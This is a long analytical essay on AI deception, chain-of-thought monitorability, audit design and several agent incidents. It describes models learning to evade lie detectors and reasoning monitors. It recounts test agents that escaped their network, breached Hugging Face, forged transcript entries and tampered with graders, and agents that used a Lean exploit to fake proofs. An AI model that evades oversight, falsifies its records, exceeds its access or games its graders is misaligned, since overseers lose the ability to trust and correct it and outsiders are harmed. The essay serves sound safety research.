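With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector's catch rate dropped below about 75%. The model then lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. GPT-4o labelled which answers were lies, and its labels matched human judgements 91% of the time.

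Under GRPO, the strength of the KL penalty also had a large effect on how often the model lied. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught 91% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

Those last two detectors differ only in the threshold for an alarm. The first wrongly flags 0.1% of truthful answers and the second 1%, so for every 10,000 truthful answers the second sends 90 more to an expensive reviewer. That seems a small expense for an honest model, but the detector is meant to save on reviewers, and a developer who considered only that saving would choose the first threshold.

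### Why the same detector can produce honesty or evasion

A simple average suggests that these models should have stayed honest with much weaker detectors. If the detector catches a share c of lies, a lie picked at random earns

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

and the truth earns 1, so lying should pay only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. GRPO produced mostly dishonest models with detectors that caught twice that share.

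The model could do this because it tried many answers and found some lies that passed. Those earned 2 points regardless of how many other lies the detector would have caught. The detector's catch rate was measured on lies that other language models had written for the dataset, so it is a poor guide to how well the detector catches lies that a model has learned to tell because they pass.

To find lies that the detector misses, a model first needs a reward model that has learned the detector's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave think that when the detector caught 91% of the lies in the data, the reward model failed to learn what set the other 9% apart. When they used a stronger reward model, trained on the exact point values, lying generally increased at the same catch rate. The good result with an accurate detector may therefore depend partly on a reward model too crude to learn the detector's remaining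 weaknesses. Larger reward models can learn from fewer examples, so a 90% catch rate might not be enough for them.

DPO gives the model much less opportunity to search for lies that the detector misses. The model trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, and seems to learn roughly how often reviewers prefer lies, but not which lies get through. The KL penalty also limits the search, by keeping the model close to a starting version that was already mostly honest. A detector that catches 68% of lies has the same weaknesses in every run, but a model under a strong penalty doesn't change enough to exploit them.

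In one respect, the experiment was an easier test for the detector than real use might be. The detector read the internal numbers of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only through the wording of its answers. If a developer attached a detector to the model in training, training might also change that model's internal signs of deception.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found no clear trend with size. Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, which should make evasion less likely. But developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak KL penalties, so these may lack the safeguard that kept Cundy and Gleave's models from learning to evade the 68% detector.

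### Restoring readable reasoning

A developer might be able to reverse the damage after penalties have taught a model to hide its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to pass the visible tests in programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. The researchers chose a version of the model that cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those.

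They then trained this version further, without a monitor and without any labels for good or bad behaviour. The new reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the program that follows it. For each problem, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by a program. Apart from an adjustment for the program's length, each piece earns

ln [ P(program | its own reasoning) / average of P(program | each piece of reasoning) ]

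Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and the model would write a certain program with 60% probability after the program's own reasoning and with 10%, 5% and 5% probability after the other three. The average is 20%, and 60% is three times that, so the program's own reasoning scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If the program were equally likely after all four, its reasoning would provide no information about which program the model would write, and the score would be 0.

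A model could in principle collect this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its programs. To discourage that, the method penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different programs. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning, because a model whose reasoning is usually informative could still hide what it is doing in the cases that matter.

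The first four rows of the table come from Anwar and colleagues, and the last two follow from them.

| | After training to evade the monitor | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs that cheat** | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| **Programs that really work** | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| **Monitor's catch rate** | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| **Monitor's false-positive rate** | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| **Undetected cheats, as a share of all programs** | 85% | 17% |
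| **Alarms, as a share of all programs** | 1.6% | 13% |

Undetected cheating fell mostly because the model cheated less. If only the catch rate had changed, 54% of all programs would still have been undetected cheats. Alarms became eight times as frequent even though the model cheated less.

Longer reasoning explains little of this. When Anwar and colleagues trained another copy just to write reasoning of about the same length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

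The share of working programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6% mostly because the model began to use programming skill it already had. Anwar and colleagues combined the reasoning of one version with the program writing of the other and found that most of the gain came from the new reasoning. Given that reasoning, the old version would have written correct programs too, but its earlier training had steered it towards cheating.

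This result is more encouraging than Wolf and colleagues' result with reward models, where an agent that had overoptimised never recovered under a corrected auditor. But the recovery here was incomplete. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats, and about a quarter of the programs seem to have failed even the visible tests, compared with 2.5% before.

The evidence for reversing this kind of damage comes from a model with only 7 billion parameters. Anwar and colleagues also tested restoration after other kinds of damage on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters. In one test, the model had been trained on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that read its reasoning. Restoration cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.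 In another test, they had trained the model to shorten its reasoning. On science questions, restoration recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

Large models can therefore recover from some damage, but the study doesn't establish that they can recover after training has rewarded them for evading a monitor. Anwar and colleagues also say it isn't yet clear whether the gains would survive further training or hold up against a model that adapts to evade monitoring again.

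### Two policies for detectors

One policy is to keep at least some detectors out of training. The best argument for it is that a developer needs a way to tell afterwards whether a model is honest or has learned to evade detection. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the detector used in training would have flagged few answers from either the model that lied in 8% of its answers or the one that lied in 93%. A detector kept out of training has a better chance of telling them apart.

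Keeping a detector out of training doesn't by itself make a model more honest, since the developer still has to correct whatever the detector finds. The detector can also lose its independence through selection. If the developer keeps retraining the model until the detector flags nothing, the final version may be one whose deception the detector misses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed cheating may favour cheating that goes undetected. A few rounds of selection put much less pressure on a model than millions of training episodes, but the developer should count them.

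The other policy is to train on detectors that are accurate enough. The best argument for this is that training without a detector can reward deception too. Without a detector, Cundy and Gleave's cheap reviewers would have preferred the lie in 73% of comparisons. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied 8% of the time, even under GRPO. A developer who refuses to use the detector gives up that improvement.

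The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) applies a similar argument to models' reasoning. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, wants to preserve monitorability. But it accepts that future research might favour process supervision, which scores a model's reasoning as well as its result, even if this makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

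The two policies conflict only if a developer has a single detector. Cundy and Gleave themselves recommend combining them. They advise using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, and keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted. For the training, they prefer a method like DPO and a strong KL penalty.

The second monitor has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each catches 90% of ordinary lies. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second would catch 90% of the lies that get past the first. If the monitors share training data and blind spots, the second might catch almost none of them. After training, a dishonest model's lies are mostly those the first monitor misses, so the second monitor's catch rate on those lies is the one that matters. Measuring it requires an outside check, such as having experts compare a sample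 of the model's answers with the facts.

In one of Cundy and Gleave's dishonest models, many lies scored just low enough to avoid an alarm but still higher than truthful answers. The same detector with a lower threshold could have caught many of them, though with more false alarms. A developer can't count on this, because a model trained against the lower threshold would probably have learned to score below that one too.

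### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI follows the first policy for reasoning and aims not to grade a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's position has been less clear. Redwood Research says Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to graders because the company's priorities were unclear about whether to avoid this. Redwood adds that protecting readable reasoning wasn't a top priority because Anthropic doesn't rely much on it in its risk reports.

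Both companies have since graded reasoning by mistake. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Redwood estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward. It also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a training record and checks whether the score changes.

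In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that it had also made the mistake in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. The evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

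Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But a test of average monitorability could miss a rare change. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered its score only then, the penalty would affect 15 training episodes in a million (Redwood's post gives 150, an arithmetic error). In a very large training run, this might still train the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning or its test result. Redwood estimates the chance that the grading suppressed something of this kind at around 3%.

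Preventing such accidents wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning readable. Redwood notes that companies train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a habit of hiding something could pass from one model to the next. Training that scores only answers can also change the reasoning behind them. Redwood therefore thinks critics shouldn't focus too much on whether companies grade the reasoning directly.

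### Less reasoning to read

Reasoning may become less useful to monitors even if no company grades it. In March 2026, OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Better basic training and some design changes let models solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs can increase a model's control over what it writes.

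*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to protect visible reasoning as evidence.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, also finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content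 out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty keeping this up when the reasoning is very long. The study doesn't measure how often they do this without being told.

Not grading a model's reasoning can preserve its tendency to write down its plans, but can't make writing them down necessary. If Astra can do a task without working through it in writing, a monitor may find nothing suspicious in its written reasoning because Astra never wrote its plan there.

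Monitors that see only actions are an imperfect substitute. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

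## Agents that expected a check: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI escaped their test network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents already knew how to produce correct answers, but they expected an auditor to check how they had obtained them. They broke in mainly to learn how to fool the auditor, which did not exist.

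The most detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation from August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also relied heavily on AI analysts, whose reliability is a separate question.

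### Tasks that no model had solved

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it turned off some of the usual safeguards. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough compute to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

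Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of cases nobody can get the flag through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but those that were stuck explored their surroundings and found they could leave notes for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. Agents in training had been doing this since May. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked the server out, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not realise how important the messages were, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had started a new message board and found another way to reach the internet.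 Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the main board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

### The check the agents had read about

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags. Any of them could then skip the task and produce a correct answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

The agents didn't submit these answers and stop, because they had read the published description of the test. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) quotes the description, which makes obtaining the flag "a necessary but not sufficient condition for success". An AI judge must also find that the agent used the intended weakness. The agents had understood the description correctly, but OpenAI's own version of the grader left out the judge.

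Agents that had seen their flag too early called themselves "poisoned". They thought the judge would look for the flag's first appearance in their transcript and disqualify them. So hundreds of agents worked on ways to swap the target program for an easier one, alter their records or tamper with the grading. One agent with a large budget assigned many of these tasks.

The agents were looking for information about the grader and hoped to find records of other runs of the test at Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.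 Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the expected check wasn't the only motive, although a record of an honest solution would also have helped an agent pass that check.

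### What the agents tried to hide

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Some developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries of this kind. All the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had removed anything already on record, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes.

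OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That claim is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the transcripts came from different logs.

The agents mostly tried to get past automated graders and security software, and rarely thought about deceiving people. They did not try to disguise their reasoning, even though a judge with the full transcript could have read it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it", and another refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did, partly because they saw no way to reach one.

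These agents weren't a typical sample. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat.

### Audits that encourage concealment

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by the economists Gans and Holden (2026), offers a model of what went wrong. They examine when random audits make an agent that can hide its actions prefer to follow the rules.

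They start from Becker's 1968 theory of crime, which the Princeton inspection game is also based on. In that theory, a heavier penalty can make up for fewer inspections. This has limits with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. An AI developer faces no such limit when setting a penalty in the training reward, because the penalty is only a number.

In 1990 the economist Arun Malik added that offenders can spend effort on not getting caught. Gans and Holden apply this to AI agents. Their agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and if it chooses the violation, it also chooses how much to conceal. Let G be the net gain from the violation, compared with the authorised action. The principal audits with probability p and imposes a sanction S on any violation it detects. Concealment at level e costs the agent c(e) and leaves a chance d(e) that an audit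 will detect the violation. The violation is then worth

G − c(e) − p × d(e) × S

more than the authorised action. To deter it, the principal needs

p × S ≥ (G − c(e)) / d(e)

for every level of concealment the agent could choose. Concealment lowers the top of the fraction because it costs something, but it also lowers the bottom. If it reduces detection by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain, the principal needs more audits or a heavier sanction than an open violation would require.

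The principal in this model commits to its audit rate, so it avoids the problem in the inspection game, where the auditor stops checking once the agent behaves.

### A worked example

Suppose the gain from a violation is 10 and the sanction is 50. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. Concealing the violation lowers the detection rate to 30% but subtracts 4 from the agent's payoff. The table shows the agent's expected payoff from each choice, with the authorised action set at 0.

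| Audit rate | Open violation | Concealed violation | What the agent does | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 5.5 | 4.5 | Violates openly | 9% |
| **20%** | 1 | 3 | Violates and conceals | 6% |
| **30%** | −3.5 | 1.5 | Violates and conceals | 9% |
| **40%** | −8 | 0 | Follows the rules | no violations |

When the principal doubles its audits from 10% to 20%, the catch rate falls from 9% to 6%. The agent still violates every time, but a principal that counted only the violations it caught would see a third fewer and might conclude that the agent was behaving better. If the principal triples its audits to 30%, it catches no more violations than it did at 10%.

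At an audit rate of 40%, a concealed violation is worth exactly as much as obeying, and the table is based on the assumption that the agent then obeys. If concealment were impossible, an audit rate of about 22% would be enough. The principal could also raise the sanction to 500, and a rate of 4% would then be enough.

Concealment can also harm outsiders. Gans and Holden show that when stronger audits fail to deter an agent, it may do more damage to third parties than it would have under weaker audits. In July, an agent that simply submitted its ready-made flag would have spoiled OpenAI's measurements, but Hugging Face was harmed because the agents were trying to get past a check.

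### When an agent can erase the evidence

Now suppose the agent can erase every trace of the violation, which reduces its payoff by 6. An audit then finds nothing, so the violation is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the agent at any audit rate and with any sanction. In the formula, d(e) is zero and the fraction has no upper limit.

The principal then has to protect the evidence, make erasing it take more effort, or reduce the gain from the violation. Giving credit for stopping reduces the gain. If an agent earns 5 for reporting that it can't do the task by authorised means, it prefers that to the 4 it would get from committing a violation and erasing the evidence. The principal still has to audit, because an open violation that nobody checks is worth 10. With a sanction of 50, it has to audit a little over 11% of the work.

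Gans and Holden relate this to Nussim and Tabbach's 2009 result that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and the effort human offenders spend avoiding punishment.

Credit for stopping may also make agents give up too early. If an honest success earns 10 and stopping earns 5, an agent does best to stop whenever its chance of success is below one half. In the Princeton experiments, a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining abstained on nearly every problem. Early stopping is a problem for a test like ExploitGym, which is meant to show the most a model can do. A developer could estimate the size of this effect by including hard tasks it knows are solvable and counting how often agents stop on them.

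### When an agent can find out about the audit first

Rare audits with heavy sanctions have another weakness, which is that an agent may learn in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose it can find out for a cost of 2 and then violates only when it is safe. On average it gains

10 × (1 − p) − 2

and this is positive unless the principal audits at least 80% of the work. The sanction doesn't appear in the formula because the agent never violates when it would have to pay. Raising it from 50 to 5,000 therefore makes no difference. Gans and Holden prove a general version of this, in which the audit rate has a minimum that heavier sanctions can't reduce. Burnat and Davidson's simulated companies, which misreported only between known audit dates, exploited the same weakness.

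The simplest remedy is to make the random draw after the agent has finished, when there is nothing to find out beforehand.

### Which conditions failed in July

In the model, rare audits deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn before it acts whether it has been drawn for an audit, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence survived in July but the other two conditions were not met.

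The agents expected disqualification, which meant they could lose only the credit for the task. They would also have earned no credit by stopping on an impossible task. The worked example gives a similar result if the sanction is only 10 and the principal audits everything. An open violation is then worth 1, a concealed one 3 and stopping 0, so even an agent that is certain of an audit does best to violate and conceal.

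The "poisoned" agents believed that they had already lost the credit, so the threat no longer deterred them. Other agents exploited this when recruiting volunteers for experiments that could wreck the volunteers' own runs. Wijk and colleagues quote one with a very large budget left, which decided that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" and agreed to volunteer.

A principal might respond by promising leniency to agents that report their violations. But a penalty low enough to encourage reporting may be too low to deter the original violation. Gans and Holden suggest a separate sanction for continuing, so that an agent that has broken one rule still has a reason to stop. This works only if the agent can't easily continue without leaving evidence.

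OpenAI had fixed a single grader in advance, so a discovery about it could help hundreds of agents at once. Choosing at random among several graders after each submission would have made such a discovery less useful.

Random grading would not have been enough to deter exploits on the impossible tasks, though. Suppose a lenient grader and a strict one are equally likely, and an exploit scores 10 with the lenient grader and 0 with the strict one. If an honest answer scores 4 with both, the exploit has the better average, 5 against 4, but a developer could train the agent to dislike risk enough to prefer the certain 4. On an impossible task, honest work scores 0, so the exploit does at least as well with either grader, and risk aversion would not make the agent give it up.

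The evidence survived, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents could already falsify new entries and most of them stopped running before they had finished their work. Evidence is also useful only if someone examines it. OpenAI's grader never read the transcripts, and Anderson says OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests.

### A rival model of the attack

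Graber models the same incident with the agents' belief in the audit as the driving force. Let η be the danger an agent sees in attacking, ψ how far it could change the record alone, and κ how far the whole group could change it. No agent attacks unless it puts the probability of an audit above

η / (η + ψ + κ)

If η and ψ are both 1 and κ is 8, which are invented values, the threshold is 10%, compared with 50% without the group. Separating the agents from each other would therefore make an attack less likely, even if the developer knew nothing about their motives.

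The model also implies that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by convincing the agents that nobody would check how they got their flags, because they would then have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. But the agents could have submitted the ready-made flags, and the test would have measured nothing. Gans and Holden's model is more useful for getting honest work from agents than for preventing harm to outsiders, which is a separate aim.

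Graber accepts that the model describes only the several hundred agents that joined in, not the dozen or so whose discoveries made the attack possible.

### How OpenAI's reforms fare

OpenAI has blocked ExploitGym and published a plan to prevent similar incidents. Much of the plan concerns isolating high-risk agents, which will run in more tightly closed environments with several independent barriers between them and the internet. In Gans and Holden's terms, isolation gives agents fewer ways to conceal a violation and makes the remaining ones harder to use. It is the most dependable part of the plan because it also protects outsiders if deterrence fails.

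OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to its training runs and tests. This makes an audit more likely and uses evidence before an agent has had much time to alter it. The most serious alerts will reach staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made that judgement in hindsight, about agents that wrote down their plans and didn't try to disguise them. Newer models that do more of their work without visible reasoning would be harder to catch this way.

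The plan also increases the use of reward models that penalise misconduct during training. OpenAI had found that one training agent broke into the place where a reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward for it. Probing of forbidden infrastructure also became more common during one training run. But Anderson warns that adding another AI grader won't solve the problem as long as misconduct still earns a high reward, because models will learn to do it less visibly. This happened in an earlier OpenAI experiment that penalised models for flagged reasoning.

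The plan includes training models to be more honest about their failures, but it does not mention giving them credit for stopping, choosing randomly among graders, or removing impossible tasks from tests. If impossible tasks remain and stopping still earns no credit, agents will have the same reason to cheat as they did in July, but a greater chance of getting caught.

### Whether a written sanction changes what a model prefers

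Gans and Holden's most optimistic result requires that a developer can make sanctions as heavy as it likes. They point out that the developer writes the agent's objective, but concede that a nominal sanction need not change how the agent ranks its actions. This gap is serious because training on the reward a developer writes can produce a model whose preferences don't match it.

A penalty used in training affects a model only if the developer catches some violations and applies it. If the penalty is only mentioned in the prompt, the model may or may not respond to it. Tests don't normally retrain a model, so disqualification in July would have lowered an agent's score and probably had no other effect on it.

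Still, the agents in July took the threat of disqualification seriously. Some avoided looking at their own flag so they wouldn't become "poisoned". One gave up a plan to interfere with the grader after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%, which is close to the calculation in the model. Written instructions can also have a large effect without any sanction. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

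*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It describes a simulated society in which AI agents could report each other's crimes and receive sanctions. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. But the worst offender's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated each report as more conflict. The result shows that a strong instruction can outweigh a sanction, but it is weaker evidence about agents without such an instruction.

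*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares incidents of this kind with theories of crime. It finds no sign in the record that the prospect of a sanction stopped an AI system from offending, but it does find parallels to what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change how they offend instead of stopping. The agent in the worked example changes how it offends when the audit rate rises from 10% to 20%.

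None of this evidence tests the formula's assumption that making a sanction five times as heavy deters violations as well as auditing five times as often. A developer could test it by giving agents the same impossible tasks under different audit rates, sanctions and credits for stopping, and measuring violations independently. Until then, credit for stopping looks like the safer choice, because a developer can see and reward every stop in training but can punish only the violations it catches.

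### Proof-writing agents that called the bluff

In a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, some agents cheated after deciding that a threat was empty. The researchers gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in the formal language Lean. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, quotes their instructions, which warned that the system would catch any cheating and that the proof would be "rejected with zero credit". According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, only the automatic grader was there to enforce this threat.

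In about an hour the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the software around Lean that let it change the meaning of a conjecture's symbols, making the statement trivially true without changing its text. The system placed every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 conjectures.

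The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine per cent used the trick without hesitation, 5% refused at first but then gave in, 24% protested or reported the cheating, and 62% never noticed it. One agent that gave in had seen others cheat without consequence and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

Even if the grader had detected the trick, the only penalty would have been losing credit for that proof. Honest work was also becoming less rewarding, because each problem closed as soon as somebody submitted an accepted solution. An agent that spent an hour on a real proof could lose the problem to one that cheated in seconds. In the model, this raises the net gain from a violation while the expected sanction falls to zero.

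The threats in the two cases were similar, but OpenAI's agents expected a check and worked hard to hide what they did, while DeepMind's cheating agents came to expect none and left their false proofs in a library that everyone could read.

The model doesn't explain why some agents refused. Of the 38 that knew about the trick, 24 objected to it, although using it would have earned them credit at almost no risk. One tested the flaw, confirmed that it worked, then warned the others and stopped taking part. In OpenAI's case, nearly every established agent on the board joined the attack and none reported it. How the companies trained their models may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's agents were also mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat, while DeepMind's had an official way to complain.

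That official channel was a feedback tool, which the agents used to file bug reports and demand that the organisers disqualify the cheats. Nobody was monitoring it, and the researchers read the complaints only after the run. DeepMind's agents also could not challenge a proof or remove it from the library themselves. The Next Web notes that the open communication that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it, so cutting it off would have removed this source of warnings.

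Reports from other agents can supplement random audits with little extra effort, but somebody has to act on them quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, but in DeepMind's case the agents had already used up every remaining conjecture by that point.

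## AI auditors reading the records of other AI agents

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far more material than they could read, so they had AI systems read most of it. The agents being audited had never trained on this auditor's verdicts, so they had not learned to evade it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that outside organisations and governments, as well as AI companies, now use AI monitors. An auditor that no agent has adapted to may still be inaccurate, or make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

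### The investigators' AI analysts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and Semafor compares their total length to about 10,000 novels. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, often with one copy directing many others. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and gave them free computing credits. They used roughly $400,000 of the credits, or about $300 per transcript, though some of that paid for analysing the message board.

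The analysts searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. They rated what they found from 1 to 5 for importance, and the investigators then read a small selection themselves. The analysts' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

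Some of the analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A general instruction to look for deception was evidently not enough, since an early sweep missed the false entries that agents had put into their own records. The investigators found these in follow-up work, and a new sweep specifically for tampering led them to at least 96 cases.

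The analysts also tended to adopt the view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case said the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had given their approval.

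*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on a similar weakness. An AI auditor reviewed 150 borderline decisions that lacked some of the evidence the rules required. In most of the set-ups, the AI system that had made the decision could then reply. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved the decision, although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%. The auditor made no wrong approvals in the 25 cases without a reply, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

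An agent can't reply to an auditor that reads its transcript afterwards, but the transcript already contains the agent's reasons for what it did. An auditor could avoid those reasons by reading only the actions, but it would then miss misconduct that shows up only in the reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues add that they couldn't rule out that their analysts had deliberately deceived them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have.

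The investigators could check some of the analysts' work against facts. For example, the analysts had estimated when each action took place, and OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. They had no such check on what the analysts said about an agent's motives. The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have read this much in six days, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

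### A test with human labels

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 AI models working on software and research problems, intended for measuring how accurate such auditors are. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and labelled what the agents had done. The most relevant kinds of misconduct here are reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking the rules of the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

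METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors in 2025 caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In one surprising miss, an agent asked to make a program run faster instead slowed the clock that the scoring program used by a factor of a thousand. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, was shown the altered code but gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

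Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test in October 2026 with two of its original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited a shared scoring function to always give itself a passing grade. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they wanted to stay close to METR's.

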